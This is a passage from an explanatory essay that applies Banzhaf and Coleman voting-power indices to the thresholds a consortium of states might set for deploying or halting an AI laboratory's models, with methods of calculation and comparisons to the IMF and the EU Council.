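The drafters could close the gap by lowering either threshold. Lowering the halt threshold from 30 to 27 would let C and D stop the work. Lowering the deployment threshold from 75 to 73 would let A, B and E release a model over the objections of C and D. Smaller reductions would have no effect, because no group has exactly 28, 29 or 74 votes.

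### When both motions can pass

If the halt threshold is too low, one group may vote to deploy a model while another votes to halt it. Two groups with no members in common have at most 100 votes between them, so they can both succeed only if the deployment and halt thresholds add up to 100 or less.

| Halt threshold | Sum with the deployment threshold of 75 | Groups with only one of the two powers |
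|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95 | B alone, C with E, and D with E can halt but cannot block a deployment |
| 26 | 101 | None |
| 30 | 105 | C with D can block a deployment but cannot halt |

If the halt threshold is 20 votes, A, B and C can deploy a model with their 80 votes while D and E halt it with their 20. The same conflict can arise between A, B and D on one side and C and E on the other, or between B and the other four members.

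A sum above 100 rules out such conflicts whatever the weights are, but a sum of 100 or less allows them only with some weights. Thresholds of 76 and 24, for example, sum to exactly 100, yet no division of these five members lets both motions pass. Drafters who want a low sum therefore need to check the actual weights, and recheck them whenever new investment changes the votes.

The test applies only to motions about the same system, because a member can consistently support releasing one model and halting the training of another. It also assumes members do not change their minds between votes. If A votes for a release in March and for a halt in April, both motions may pass whatever the thresholds are, and the later decision would normally replace the earlier one.

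A low sum may be deliberate, since some states may want a small group to be able to halt a model whose release it could not have blocked. The drafters then have to specify which decision prevails, and their choice changes the effective thresholds. If halts prevail and a halt needs 20 votes, a deployment is secure only with 81 votes in favour, so A, B and C can no longer guarantee one. If deployments prevail, a halt is secure only with 26 votes, because a smaller group loses whenever everyone else votes to deploy. Either way, the effective thresholds add up to 101, and the two votes become duals.

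### Ending a halt

The same test applies to a halt and a restart. Suppose a halt needs 30 votes and a restart needs a majority of 51. A can stop the work alone, and the other four can restart it at once with their 60 votes. A can then call another halt, and the thresholds allow this cycle to repeat indefinitely.

Critics of rules that let a minority act often object that a later majority can reverse what the minority has done. Vermeule suggests using such rules only for decisions that are irreversible or hard to reverse, such as releasing information. That does not suit halts, which are attractive partly because members can lift them. He also suggests protecting the minority's decision with further rules, and a high threshold for restarting would protect a halt in this way.

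The dual of a halt vote at 30 is a restart vote at 71. Any group that can order a halt can then keep it in place, and no other group can. With a restart threshold of 75, C and D could prolong a halt that they could not have ordered. With a restart threshold of 51, keeping a halt in place takes 50 votes, so A could order a halt alone but could not keep it in place alone.

With a restart threshold of 71, A could keep the laboratory closed indefinitely, which is a serious drawback. A fixed minimum pause would be a compromise. For example, 30 votes could halt training and operation for at least 60 days, after which 51 votes could restart the work. A minority could then force a pause but not end the project, as long as the rules also prevented it from calling another halt on the same grounds.

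## Calculating the indices by hand and for many members

In the five-member laboratory, a deployment requires 75 votes and a halt requires 30. Every index can be calculated from one list of coalitions. Each member is either in favour or not, so there are 2^5 = 32 coalitions. The table gives the votes of each one. The row shows which of A and B belong to the coalition, and the column shows which of C, D and E do.

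| | None | E | D | C | D, E | C, E | C, D | C, D, E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 27 | 35 |
| B | 25 | 33 | 37 | 40 | 45 | 48 | 52 | 60 |
| A | 40 | 48 | 52 | 55 | 60 | 63 | 67 | 75 |
| A and B | 65 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 85 | 88 | 92 | 100 |

### Counting the swings

Seven of these totals are at least 75, so seven coalitions can deploy a model. The next table shows the votes that remain when each member leaves each winning coalition. A figure below 75 is a swing for the member that left, and a dash means that the member was not in the coalition.

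| Winning coalition | Votes | Without A | Without B | Without C | Without D | Without E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D, E | 75 | 35 | – | 60 | 63 | 67 |
| A, B, D | 77 | 37 | 52 | – | 65 | – |
| A, B, C | 80 | 40 | 55 | 65 | – | – |
| A, B, D, E | 85 | 45 | 60 | – | 73 | 77 |
| A, B, C, E | 88 | 48 | 63 | 73 | – | 80 |
| A, B, C, D | 92 | 52 | 67 | 77 | 80 | – |
| All five | 100 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 88 | 92 |

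Every figure in A's column is below 75, so A has seven swings. B belongs to six of the coalitions but has only five swings, because the other four members still have exactly 75 votes if B leaves the last coalition. C and D have three each, and E has one.

Seven coalitions win and 25 fail, so B's power to prevent a deployment is 5/7 = 0.714 and its power to initiate one is 5/25 = 0.20. For E, the figures are 1/7 = 0.143 and 1/25 = 0.04.

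For the halt vote, it is quicker to start from the coalitions that fail, because only eight have fewer than 30 votes. This time, we add each missing member separately and count a swing for that member if the total reaches 30 or more.

| Failing coalition | Votes | With A | With B | With C | With D | With E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| E | 8 | 48 | 33 | 23 | 20 | – |
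| D | 12 | 52 | 37 | 27 | – | 20 |
| C | 15 | 55 | 40 | – | 27 | 23 |
| D, E | 20 | 60 | 45 | 35 | – | – |
| C, E | 23 | 63 | 48 | – | 35 | – |
| B | 25 | 65 | – | 40 | 37 | 33 |
| C, D | 27 | 67 | 52 | – | – | 35 |

A has eight swings, B has six, and C, D and E have two each. Eight coalitions lose and 24 win, so B's power to initiate a halt is 6/8 = 0.75 and its power to prevent one is 6/24 = 0.25.

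The members might take ordinary decisions, such as budgets, by a simple majority of 51 votes. Sixteen coalitions then win, and removing members from all of them one at a time is tedious. A formula in Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues (2019), *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games*, makes this unnecessary:

swings = 2 × (winning coalitions that include the member) − (all winning coalitions)

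A member's swings equal the number of winning coalitions that include it minus the number that do not. Each winning coalition that includes the member either depends on its vote or would win without it. Those that would win without it match, one to one, the winning coalitions that do not include the member, so the subtraction leaves only those that depend on its vote.

A belongs to 14 of the 16 winning coalitions, so it has 2 × 14 − 16 = 12 swings. B, C and D each belong to ten and have four swings. E belongs to eight and has no swings.

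The formula also provides a check on hand counts. Twice any whole number is even, so each member's number of swings must be odd if the number of winning coalitions is odd, and even if it is even. The deployment counts are all odd and the halt counts are all even, as the formula requires.

The results for all three votes are:

| Vote | Measure | A (40) | B (25) | C (15) | D (12) | E (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
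| Deployment at 75 (7 of 32 coalitions win) | Swings | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| | Power to prevent | 1 | 0.714 | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.143 |
| | Power to initiate | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Halt at 30 (24 of 32 win) | Swings | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | Power to prevent | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| | Power to initiate | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Simple majority at 51 (16 of 32 win) | Swings | 12 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
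| | Power to prevent | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| | Power to initiate | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

In the majority vote, the two indices are equal because exactly half of the coalitions win. E has no power in that vote but has some power over both deployments and halts.

### Counting by total weight

Each new member doubles the number of coalitions. Nine members have 512, which a spreadsheet can handle, but thirty have more than a billion. These don't have to be listed one by one, because a swing depends only on how many votes the other members cast in total.

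Suppose a motion needs T votes to pass and a member has w votes. The member's swings are the coalitions of other members whose votes total from T − w to T − 1, because the motion then passes with the member's votes and fails without them.

For E, which has eight votes, the range is 67 to 74 in the deployment vote, 22 to 29 in the halt vote and 43 to 50 in the majority vote. It remains to count how many coalitions of A, B, C and D fall in each range. A technique called dynamic programming does this by adding the members one at a time and keeping a tally of the totals they can reach. Staudacher, Kóczy and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Power Indices for Weighted Voting Games via Dynamic Programming*, set out the rule for adding a member with w votes:

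new count for total x = old count for x + old count for x − w

The first term counts the coalitions without the new member, and the second counts those with it.

| Member added | Totals that the members so far can reach |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| D (12) | 0, 12 |
| C (15) | 0, 12, 15, 27 |
| B (25) | 0, 12, 15, 25, 27, 37, 40, 52 |
| A (40) | 0, 12, 15, 25, 27, 37, 40 (twice), 52 (twice), 55, 65, 67, 77, 80, 92 |

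The last row has one total from 67 to 74, the 67 votes of A, C and D, so E has one swing in the deployment vote. Two totals, 25 and 27, are in the range from 22 to 29, so E has two swings in the halt vote. No total is in the range from 43 to 50, so E is powerless in the majority vote. All three results agree with the hand count.

Mathematicians often write the same tally as a generating function, a polynomial in which each member contributes one factor. For A, B, C and D it is:

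(1 + x^40)(1 + x^25)(1 + x^15)(1 + x^12)

After multiplication, each exponent is a vote total and its coefficient is the number of coalitions with that total. The term 2x^40, for example, represents two coalitions, A alone and B with C. The method saves work because coalitions with the same total share one term. Four members form 16 coalitions, which need 14 terms, but a body with hundreds of members and a few thousand votes has far fewer terms than coalitions.

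A program that keeps the tally in a single list has to update it from the highest total down. If it starts from the lowest, it adds D's 12 votes to the total of 0, then adds them again to the 12 it has just recorded, which counts D twice.

It is not necessary to build a separate tally for each member. Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, counts the coalitions of all members once and then takes each member out by reversing the rule:

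count without the member for x = full count for x − count without the member for x − w

In the laboratory, for example, two coalitions have 60 votes, and two coalitions without E have 52. Adding E to each 52-vote coalition produces both of the 60-vote coalitions, so no coalition without E has 60 votes. The full tally also gives the number of winning coalitions, which is needed along with the number of swings to calculate Coleman's indices.

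When the threshold is high, counting the votes outside a coalition is faster than counting the votes inside it. A coalition can deploy a model if the members outside it have no more than 25 votes, so a tally of totals from 0 to 25 can replace one from 0 to 74. For the IMF's threshold of 85 percent, this reduced Kurz's counting time from 4.73 seconds to 0.67.

Bodies with many equal members are easier still. Aziz and Paterson (2008), in *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games*, show that the work stays manageable when there are only a few different weights. Suppose a laboratory has one member with 40 votes and 30 members with two votes each, and requires 75 votes for a deployment. A small member has a swing only if the large member and exactly 17 of the other 29 small ones are in favour, with 74 votes between them. There are 51,895,935 ways to choose those 17. A winning coalition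 needs the large member and at least 18 small ones, so there are 194,129,627 winning coalitions. Each small member's power to prevent is the number of swings divided by the number of winning coalitions, or about 0.267.

A rule with two conditions, such as Forethought's requirement of two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders, needs a tally that records both the votes and the number of founders in each coalition. Kurz describes this extension and warns that the tally can grow quickly as conditions are added. With nine founders, the founder count runs only from 0 to 9, so it should cause no difficulty.

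### The cost of each method

No known method calculates the indices quickly for every possible set of weights. Matsui and Matsui prove in *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* that even deciding whether the smallest member is powerless is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is always fast. Their proof uses a member with one vote and a threshold just above half. That member has a swing only if the others can split into two groups with equal votes, and finding an equal split in a long list of large numbers is known to be hard.

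In practice, the difficulty depends on how many votes there are. The work in dynamic programming grows with the number of members multiplied by the threshold, or by the total votes minus the threshold if that is smaller. This is trivial for a total of 100 votes. If a laboratory gave one vote for every dollar of a 100-billion-dollar investment, the tally could need billions of entries. With five members, it would be much easier to list the 32 coalitions.

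Full enumeration works with any weights, but Leech (2002), in *Computing Power Indices for Large Voting Games*, found it practical only up to about 30 members. Faster computers have raised that limit somewhat, but each doubling in speed allows only one more member.

Kurz's exact calculation for the IMF's 188 members took less than three seconds for the Banzhaf measures and less than seven minutes for the Shapley–Shubik indices, which also require the number of members in each coalition. The main practical problem was that the counts were too large for standard 64-bit integers. For more than about 60 members, the software must handle longer integers, or the counts may overflow and give wrong results.

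*Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) reduces the work further by multiplying the polynomials with the fast Fourier transform, a standard technique for long multiplications. For the Banzhaf measures of all n members with threshold T, the work grows as n + T log T, compared with nT for the earlier methods. This could help with thousands of shareholders, but it would hardly matter for a laboratory governed by a few dozen states.

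Approximation was more attractive before exact methods became this fast. The game theorist Guillermo Owen treated the votes of the other members as a random total that follows the normal distribution (the bell curve). A member's Banzhaf measure is then the area under the curve between T − w and T. The approximation works well when there are many small members but badly when there are a few large ones. In the majority vote, it gives E a measure of about 0.125, but E is powerless because the other members' totals jump from 40 to 52, and the smooth curve misses this gap.

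Leech's own method lists every way in which the m largest members can vote and applies the normal approximation only to the rest. On the IMF's weights, Owen's approximation overestimated Japan's Banzhaf measure by 35 percent because it treated the very large vote of the United States as part of a smoothly distributed total. Counting the five largest members exactly reduced the error for Japan to under 0.4 percent, and counting the ten largest made it negligible.

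Counting more members exactly does not always reduce the error at first. In Leech's artificial body of 100 members, the error in the sixth-largest member's Banzhaf measure was about 6 percent with one member counted exactly, 23 percent with four, and 0.5 percent with eight, so it is sensible to increase m until the results stop changing. The IMF test is also little guide to accuracy at very high thresholds. Leech's Banzhaf measure for the United States in that test was 0.76, which would be impossible under the 85 percent rule because so few coalitions win.

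Random sampling draws coalitions at random and counts how often a member is decisive. Matsui and Matsui note that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. That is acceptable when a fair proportion of coalitions win, but almost none do when winning requires 85 percent of the votes. For the IMF in 2016, Kurz counted about 4.5 × 10^51 winning coalitions out of 2^188, or roughly one in 87,000.

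A sample of 10,000 coalitions would therefore have almost a nine in ten chance of containing no winning coalitions. Every member's estimated power to prevent would then be zero divided by zero, even for the United States, which has a veto. A million draws would include only 11 or 12 winning coalitions on average. Estimating the number of winning coalitions to within about 1 percent would take roughly 870 million draws, while calculating it exactly takes seconds. More elaborate sampling can reduce the number of draws needed, but there is little reason to use it here.

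The same problem arises in reverse when the threshold for a halt is very low. In the dual of the IMF's 85 percent vote, only one coalition in 87,000 would fail, and the power to initiate a halt is calculated from those failing coalitions.

| Method | What the work grows with | Result | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration | 2^n | Exact | Up to about 30 members, with any weights |
| Dynamic programming | n × T, or n × (total votes − T + 1) if smaller | Exact | Many members with moderate whole-number votes |
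| Leech's method | n × 2^m | Approximate | Very many members, a few of them large |
| Random sampling | Number of draws | Approximate | Thresholds near half of the votes |

For a laboratory of states, dynamic programming should nearly always be enough.

### Common errors

The most common mistake is probably confusing "at least" with "more than". If a program requires more than 75 votes for a deployment, the threshold rises to 76, which gives B a veto and leaves E powerless. The swings become 6, 6, 2, 2 and 0. The mistake makes no difference in the halt vote, because no coalition has exactly 30 votes, so testing a program on only one type of vote may not reveal it.

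Rounding the weights can cause equally serious errors. Suppose the members' voting weights are their exact shares of investment: 40.4, 25.4, 14.6, 12.0 and 7.6 percent. These round to the familiar 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8. But with the exact weights, A, C, D and E have only 74.6 percent, short of the 75 percent threshold, so they cannot deploy a model without B. Rounding hides B's veto and gives E a swing that it does not have. Boratyn and colleagues describe the effect of the threshold on power, for fixed weights, as "not only discontinuous, but highly erratic", so even a small rounding error can have a large effect. Multiplying everything by ten avoids the rounding and gives weights of 404, 254, 146, 120 and 76 with a threshold of 750.

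Software may also be written on the assumption that no member can reach the threshold alone, or that the threshold is above half of the votes. Both assumptions are false for the halt vote. A has 40 votes and the threshold is 30, so the range for its swings would start at −10, when it should start at 0 and include the empty coalition. Matsui and Matsui's formulas leave out the empty coalition, which does not affect the result if every member has fewer votes than the threshold, as they assume. For A's halt vote, they would give seven swings instead of eight and a power to initiate of 7/8 instead of 1, hiding the fact that A can order a halt alone. If a program rejects low thresholds, one can calculate the dual vote at 71 instead and exchange the two Coleman indices.

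Many programs report only Banzhaf shares, which don't show that A can halt the work alone, just as they didn't show X's veto. In the halt vote the shares are 0.40, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, so A's influence looks exactly proportionate to its votes. Comparing shares between votes is also misleading. C's share barely changes between a deployment vote (0.158) and a simple majority vote (0.167), but its power to prevent falls from 0.429 to 0.25 and its power to initiate rises from 0.12 to 0.25.

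If a program reports the Banzhaf measure and the power to act, two divisions give Coleman's indices:

- power to prevent = Banzhaf measure / (2 × power to act)
- power to initiate = Banzhaf measure / (2 × (1 − power to act))

The definition of the Banzhaf measure needs checking first, because Kakimura and Terai divide the swings by 2^n instead of 2^(n−1), which halves their figures. With their definition, the first formula would put A's power to prevent a deployment at 0.5 instead of 1 and hide its veto.

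Labels in the source data can also be misleading. Leech notes in his study of the IMF's governance that accounts of the Fund commonly use "voting power" to mean a country's number or share of votes, so a column with that heading probably contains the weights used to calculate the indices.

The best protection against errors is to test a program on cases with known answers. The three votes of the five-member laboratory cover a threshold below half, a powerless member and a coalition that exactly meets the threshold. Staudacher and colleagues give another case, with weights of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 6. Thirteen coalitions win, and the swings are 11, 5, 3, 3 and 3.

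## Reading how influence shifts between large and small members

The five-member laboratory requires 75 votes for a deployment and only 30 for a halt. Comparing these thresholds with a simple majority of 51 votes for every decision shows which members gain when deploying becomes harder and halting becomes easier. In each cell below, the number before the arrow is a member's power under simple majority, and the number after it is the member's power under the laboratory's thresholds. "Starting" is Coleman's index of the power to initiate, and "blocking" is his index of the power to prevent.

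| Power | A (40) | B (25) | C (15) and D (12), each | E (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a deployment | 0.75 → 0.28 | 0.25 → 0.20 | 0.25 → 0.12 | 0 → 0.04 |
| Block a deployment | 0.75 → 1 | 0.25 → 0.714 | 0.25 → 0.429 | 0 → 0.143 |
| Start a halt | 0.75 → 1 | 0.25 → 0.75 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0 → 0.25 |
| Block a halt | 0.75 → 0.333 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.083 | 0 → 0.083 |

A gains the power to block any deployment and to order a halt alone, but its power to start a deployment falls from 0.75 to 0.28, and its power to block a halt falls from 0.75 to 0.333. E, which has no power under simple majority, gains all four powers.

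B benefits most from the change. Under simple majority, it has no more power than D despite having about twice as many votes. Under the laboratory's thresholds, it has nearly as much power as A to block deployments and start halts, and it gives up very little.

C and D do worst. Their power to block a deployment rises and their power to start a halt stays at 0.25, but they lose more than half of their power to start a deployment and two thirds of their power to block a halt. Relative to A, they gain in the deployment vote and lose in the halt vote. A has three times C's power under simple majority, two and a third times in the deployment vote and four times in the halt vote. These rules therefore do not simply move influence from large members to small ones.

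### Moving the thresholds

The next table keeps the weights and changes only the deployment threshold. Each cell gives the power to prevent, then the power to initiate.

| Deployment threshold | Winning coalitions (of 32) | A | B | C and D, each | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 16 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0 / 0 |
| 67 | 9 | 1 / 0.391 | 0.556 / 0.217 | 0.333 / 0.130 | 0.111 / 0.043 |
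| 75 | 7 | 1 / 0.28 | 0.714 / 0.20 | 0.429 / 0.12 | 0.143 / 0.04 |
| 85 | 4 | 1 / 0.143 | 1 / 0.143 | 0.5 / 0.071 | 0.5 / 0.071 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 / 0.032 | 1 / 0.032 | 1 / 0.032 | 1 / 0.032 |

A already has a veto at a threshold of 61 votes, where its power to initiate is still 0.524. Raising the threshold further can't strengthen A's veto, but it makes A's own deployments harder to pass. If A only wants to ensure that no model is deployed without its consent, it has no reason to ask for a threshold of 75. Between 61 and 85, the other members gain blocking power, especially B, which gets a veto at 76.

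The table also makes the changes look smoother than they are. E's power to prevent a deployment is 0.143 at a threshold of 75, zero at 76 and 77, 0.2 from 78 to 80, 0.5 from 81 to 85, 0.333 from 86 to 88, zero from 89 to 92, and 1 from 93 upward. Negotiators who settle on a round number may be deciding, without knowing it, whether the smallest member has any influence.

Lowering the halt threshold has a similar effect in the other direction. If 15 votes are enough for a halt, A, B and C can each stop the work alone, so each has a power to initiate a halt of 1, while D and E each have 0.333. No member can do much to keep the work going, because the power to prevent a halt is 0.103 each for A, B and C and 0.034 each for D and E. C could also use its 15 votes to halt a model that the other four members, with 85 votes, had voted to deploy.

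### Why extreme thresholds make members more equal

At a threshold of 100, every member has to agree, so a member with eight votes is as necessary as one with 40. At a halt threshold of eight, any member can trigger a halt alone, so larger members gain no power from their extra votes. As either threshold moves toward a simple majority, the differences in weight gradually begin to matter.

A step that Kurz uses to speed up his calculations shows how this works. When a deployment needs 85 of the 100 votes, 16 votes are enough to block it. A's 40 votes and B's 25 have no more effect than 16 would, so cutting both to 16 and lowering the threshold to match leaves every winning coalition unchanged. The effective weights are then 16, 16, 15, 12 and 8, much closer together than the originals. When the threshold is low, any weight above it can be cut to equal it. If a halt needs 15 votes, the effective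 weights are 15, 15, 15, 12 and 8.

Boratyn and colleagues studied the same tendency with weights drawn at random. With two members, the larger has between half and all of the votes. If it reaches the threshold, it decides everything. Otherwise both members have to agree, and each has half of the power. The larger member's average Banzhaf share is 1.5 minus the threshold (written as a fraction), so it falls from 1 at a threshold of one half to 0.5 at unanimity.

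In simulations with three, six and nine members, the largest member's average share starts well above its average weight and falls steadily as the threshold rises. The second-largest member loses the most at first, but its share then rises to a peak before falling. Under unanimity, every member's share is 1/n, whatever the weights. B's Banzhaf share in the laboratory fits this pattern, rising from 0.167 at a threshold of 51 to 0.263 at 75 and 0.286 at 85, then falling to 0.2 at 100.

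More equal does not mean more powerful: at a threshold of 100, each member's power to initiate a deployment is only 1/31.

### The IMF between 50 and 85 percent

The same effects are far stronger in a body with many members. Leech calculated Coleman's indices for the IMF's Board of Governors using the voting weights of its 178 members in 1999, when the United States had 17.55 percent of the votes and Japan had 6.3 percent. The Board uses a threshold of 50 percent of the votes for ordinary decisions and 85 percent for the most important ones.

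| Threshold (%) | Power to act | US: prevent | US: initiate | Japan: prevent | Japan: initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 55 | 0.361 | 0.920 | 0.520 | 0.251 | 0.142 |
| 60 | 0.219 | 0.983 | 0.276 | 0.411 | 0.116 |
| 70 | 0.032 | 0.9999 | 0.033 | 0.794 | 0.026 |
| 80 | 0.0005 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.985 | 0.0005 |
| 85 | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.998 | 0.00001 |

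As the threshold rises from 50 to 85 percent, the United States' power to prevent action rises from 0.764 to 1, while its power to initiate action falls from 0.764 to about 0.00001. Most of the gain in preventive power comes by 60 percent, where its power to prevent is 0.983 and its power to initiate is 0.276. Raising the threshold further adds almost nothing to its power to prevent action and nearly eliminates its power to initiate it.

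If every member other than the United States is equally likely to vote yes or no, together they cast on average half of their 82.45 percent of the votes in favour, or about 41 percent. With 177 members, the total rarely strays far from that average. Adding the American 17.55 percent brings it to about 59 percent. If the threshold for passing a motion is lower than that, American support is enough to pass one with average backing from everyone else. A higher threshold requires unusually broad support, and random voting almost never produces enough to reach 85 percent.

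The same concentration around the average explains why the largest member has so much power when the threshold is 50 percent. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, gives the example of one member with 20 percent of the votes and the rest split equally among small members. The large member has a Banzhaf share of 48 percent when there are 50 small members and 98 percent when there are 200, because the small members' votes nearly always cancel out and leave the decision to the large one. The IMF is less extreme, partly because several other members are also large, and Leech puts the American Banzhaf share at 25.4 percent for ordinary decisions.

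At 85 percent, that share falls to 3.6 percent, almost the same as Japan's. Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom also lose share, and Italy, which had 3.3 percent of the votes, is the largest member to gain. Shares even out less in the Executive Board, where 24 directors cast the votes of all the members. The American share there falls from 22.3 to 6.5 percent, and Japan's hardly changes. A laboratory with a few dozen members or fewer should probably expect a result closer to the Executive Board's.

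These figures also apply to a laboratory that halts easily. A halt needing just over 15 percent of the votes is the dual of a decision needing 85 percent, so Coleman's two member indices change places. With the IMF's weights, the power to initiate a halt would be 1 for the United States and 0.998 for Japan, and the power to prevent one would be about 0.00001 for each. For a halt needing just over 40 percent, the indices in the row for 60 percent change places in the same way. The United States would then score 0.983 for initiating a halt and 0.276 for preventing one, so the members could stop work fairly easily and a large investor would still have some chance of keeping it going.

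### What a power to prevent of 0.998 means

Japan had no veto, although its 0.998 might suggest one. The other members had 93.7 percent of the votes, enough to pass any motion without it. To block an 85 percent decision, Japan needed allies with more than 8.7 percent of the votes, such as Germany and France together, since Germany alone was not enough.

The figure is so high because the power to prevent counts only the divisions in which a motion passes. At a threshold of 85 percent, a motion passes in about one division in 80,000, and only about one winning coalition in 184 has 90 percent of the votes or more. Any winning coalition with less than 90 percent falls below the threshold if it loses a member with 6.3 percent.

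Real motions are unlikely to look like this. IMF members seek consensus, so a proposal that reaches a formal vote probably has much more than 85 percent behind it, and Japan could not stop it alone. The 0.998 therefore does not mean that Japan could defeat 99.8 percent of the proposals it disliked.

Leech's table gives the United States a power to prevent of 1 at thresholds of 75 percent and above. At 75 and 80 percent this figure is rounded up, because the other members could still reach the threshold with their combined 82.45 percent of the votes. At 85 percent they could not, so the figure is exactly 1 and the United States has a veto.

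For an easy halt, the condition is reversed. Japan's score of 0.998 for initiating a halt would be calculated only from the divisions in which the halt fails, which are just as rare. Japan has 6.3 percent of the votes, so it would still need partners to reach the 15 percent needed for a halt.

In the five-member laboratory, C's power to prevent a deployment rises from 0.25 under simple majority to 0.429 at 75 votes, even though its vote is decisive in only three of the possible divisions instead of four. The index rises because it measures the share of winning coalitions that depend on C, and the number of winning coalitions falls faster than C's swings, from 16 to seven. Even in a small body, the index can therefore mislead a reader who takes it as a measure of how often a member's vote matters across all divisions.

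C may care more about how often a deployment goes ahead over its objection, which requires a different count. When C votes no, the other four can divide in 16 ways. They pass the motion in six of these under a simple majority and in two under a 75-vote threshold. C is overridden less often under the higher threshold mostly because the others have more trouble reaching it, not because C's own vote is more decisive.

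Some comparisons between votes are sound. A value of exactly 1 or 0 follows from the rules without assumptions about probabilities, so one can compare vetoes, the ability to act alone and powerlessness directly. The Banzhaf measure also has the same meaning in every vote, because it is not conditional on the outcome. By this measure, Japan's power falls from about one in six at a 50 percent threshold to one in 40,000 at 85 percent. Coleman's two indices are comparable if one reports the power to act beside them, since that shows how rarely their conditions are met.

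Banzhaf shares cannot be compared across thresholds because, as Leech points out, their denominator, the total number of swings of all members, changes with the threshold. The fall in the American share from 25.4 to 3.6 percent shows that members became more equal, but it greatly understates the power the United States lost, since its Banzhaf measure fell from 0.764 to 0.00002. Shares can still be used to compare members within a single vote.

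Leech is slightly wrong to write that the power of each of the five largest members falls as the threshold rises. In his own figures, Japan's Banzhaf measure rises from 0.167 at a threshold of 50 percent to 0.181 at 55 percent before falling sharply. Raising the threshold a little above half can therefore help a middling member even in absolute terms, as it helps B in the laboratory.

### Keynes's warning and the American veto

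Before anyone had an index to measure either effect, Keynes warned that a four-fifths rule would take as much power from the United States as it gave. In his first speech to the House of Lords, in May 1943, he said that the gold-producing countries, for example, might use the rule to stop the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar, even if far too much gold was flowing in. In that respect, he said, the American plan involved a "somewhat greater surrender of national sovereignty" than the British one.

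Leech's figures support the warning and suggest that Keynes understated it. Raising the required majority from 50 to 80 percent adds 0.24 to the American power to prevent action and takes 0.76 from the power to initiate it. These figures use the voting weights of 1999, not the 33 percent share that the United States expected in 1943. But even with 33 percent, American votes plus half of everyone else's would have come to only 66.5 percent, well short of 80 percent.

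His point about small groups also holds in the five-member laboratory. Under simple majority, a deployment that A wants fails only if B, C and D all refuse. If 75 votes are required, C and D can stop it together, and so can B with any one other member, including E.

Leech says the American negotiators wanted a veto because they did not trust the new institutions. He nevertheless concludes that the United States would have more influence if the IMF took every decision by simple majority, because that rule maximizes both the country's power to initiate and the Board's power to act. At the 50 percent threshold, the United States would still have a power to prevent of 0.764, compared with 0.167 for Japan.

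This conclusion depends on counting a lost opportunity and an unwanted decision as equally bad. A state that fears one very harmful decision may reasonably give up much of its power to initiate in order to rule that decision out, since a state with a power to prevent of 0.764 couldn't block nearly a quarter of the motions that pass in the model. The indices measure what a state gives up for a veto, but not whether the veto is worth it. The American negotiators' reasoning seems stronger for deploying a dangerous AI model than it was for the price of gold.

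The American position has not changed much. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* recommends a recent agreement on quotas partly because it preserves the American voting share and therefore the veto. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* puts that share at 16.5 percent since 2016, still enough to block decisions that require 85 percent of the votes. One such decision is amending the IMF's founding treaty. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* says this requires acceptance by three fifths of the members with 85 percent of the votes. The United States can therefore block any amendment that would remove its veto.

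### Current rules in the IMF and the EU Council

Calculations with newer weights give similar results for the IMF. Using the 2016 weights and exact methods, Kurz found that the United States and Japan still have almost the same Banzhaf share when the quota is 85 percent, but clearly different Shapley–Shubik shares. The absolute differences between the two indices add up to 52 percentage points across all 188 members.

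The indices disagree because they make different assumptions about support. Straffin's reading of the Shapley–Shubik index assumes that members share a single probability of voting yes, which makes motions with nearly unanimous support common. Those motions still need the American vote but not Japan's. The two countries therefore come out nearly equal at the 85 percent threshold partly because of the assumption that members vote independently, and it would be unwise to tell a large investor that a high threshold makes it no stronger than a member with a third of its votes.

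Petróczy calculated Banzhaf shares for the current 191 members at every threshold from 50 to 87 percent. The Banzhaf shares are closest to the members' vote shares at 58 or 59 percent, depending on the distance measure used. The United States' Banzhaf share is above its vote share under a simple majority and far below it at 85 percent.

The Council of the European Union is a useful second case because its governments have argued openly about blocking power. They negotiated the Treaty of Nice, which took effect in 2003, in preparation for an enlarged Council of 27 states. Leech varied the voting threshold for that Council and found that raising it increased every state's power to prevent action, though not dramatically, even for the large states. The threshold had a much larger effect on the Council's power to act, an effect that a government looking only at its own blocking power would have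 missed. At a threshold of 73.9 percent of the weighted votes, the Council's power to act was only about 0.02.

The EU has since replaced the Nice weights. A decision now needs 55 percent of the states, currently 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 percent of the population. Petróczy and Csató calculate in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (2023) that 13.2 percent of coalitions meet both conditions, so the present Council can act much more easily than the one Leech studied.

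They also varied both thresholds, and the results qualify the IMF finding. Raising the population threshold nearly always helps Germany, the largest state, and hurts small ones such as Croatia. Raising the number of states required does the opposite. In the IMF, a higher threshold made members' influence more equal because weight was the only condition. In the Council, a higher population threshold means that more coalitions fall short on population, which large states can supply. In a laboratory that requires both a share of the investment and a share of the members, the effect of a higher threshold on small members would likewise depend on which threshold was raised.

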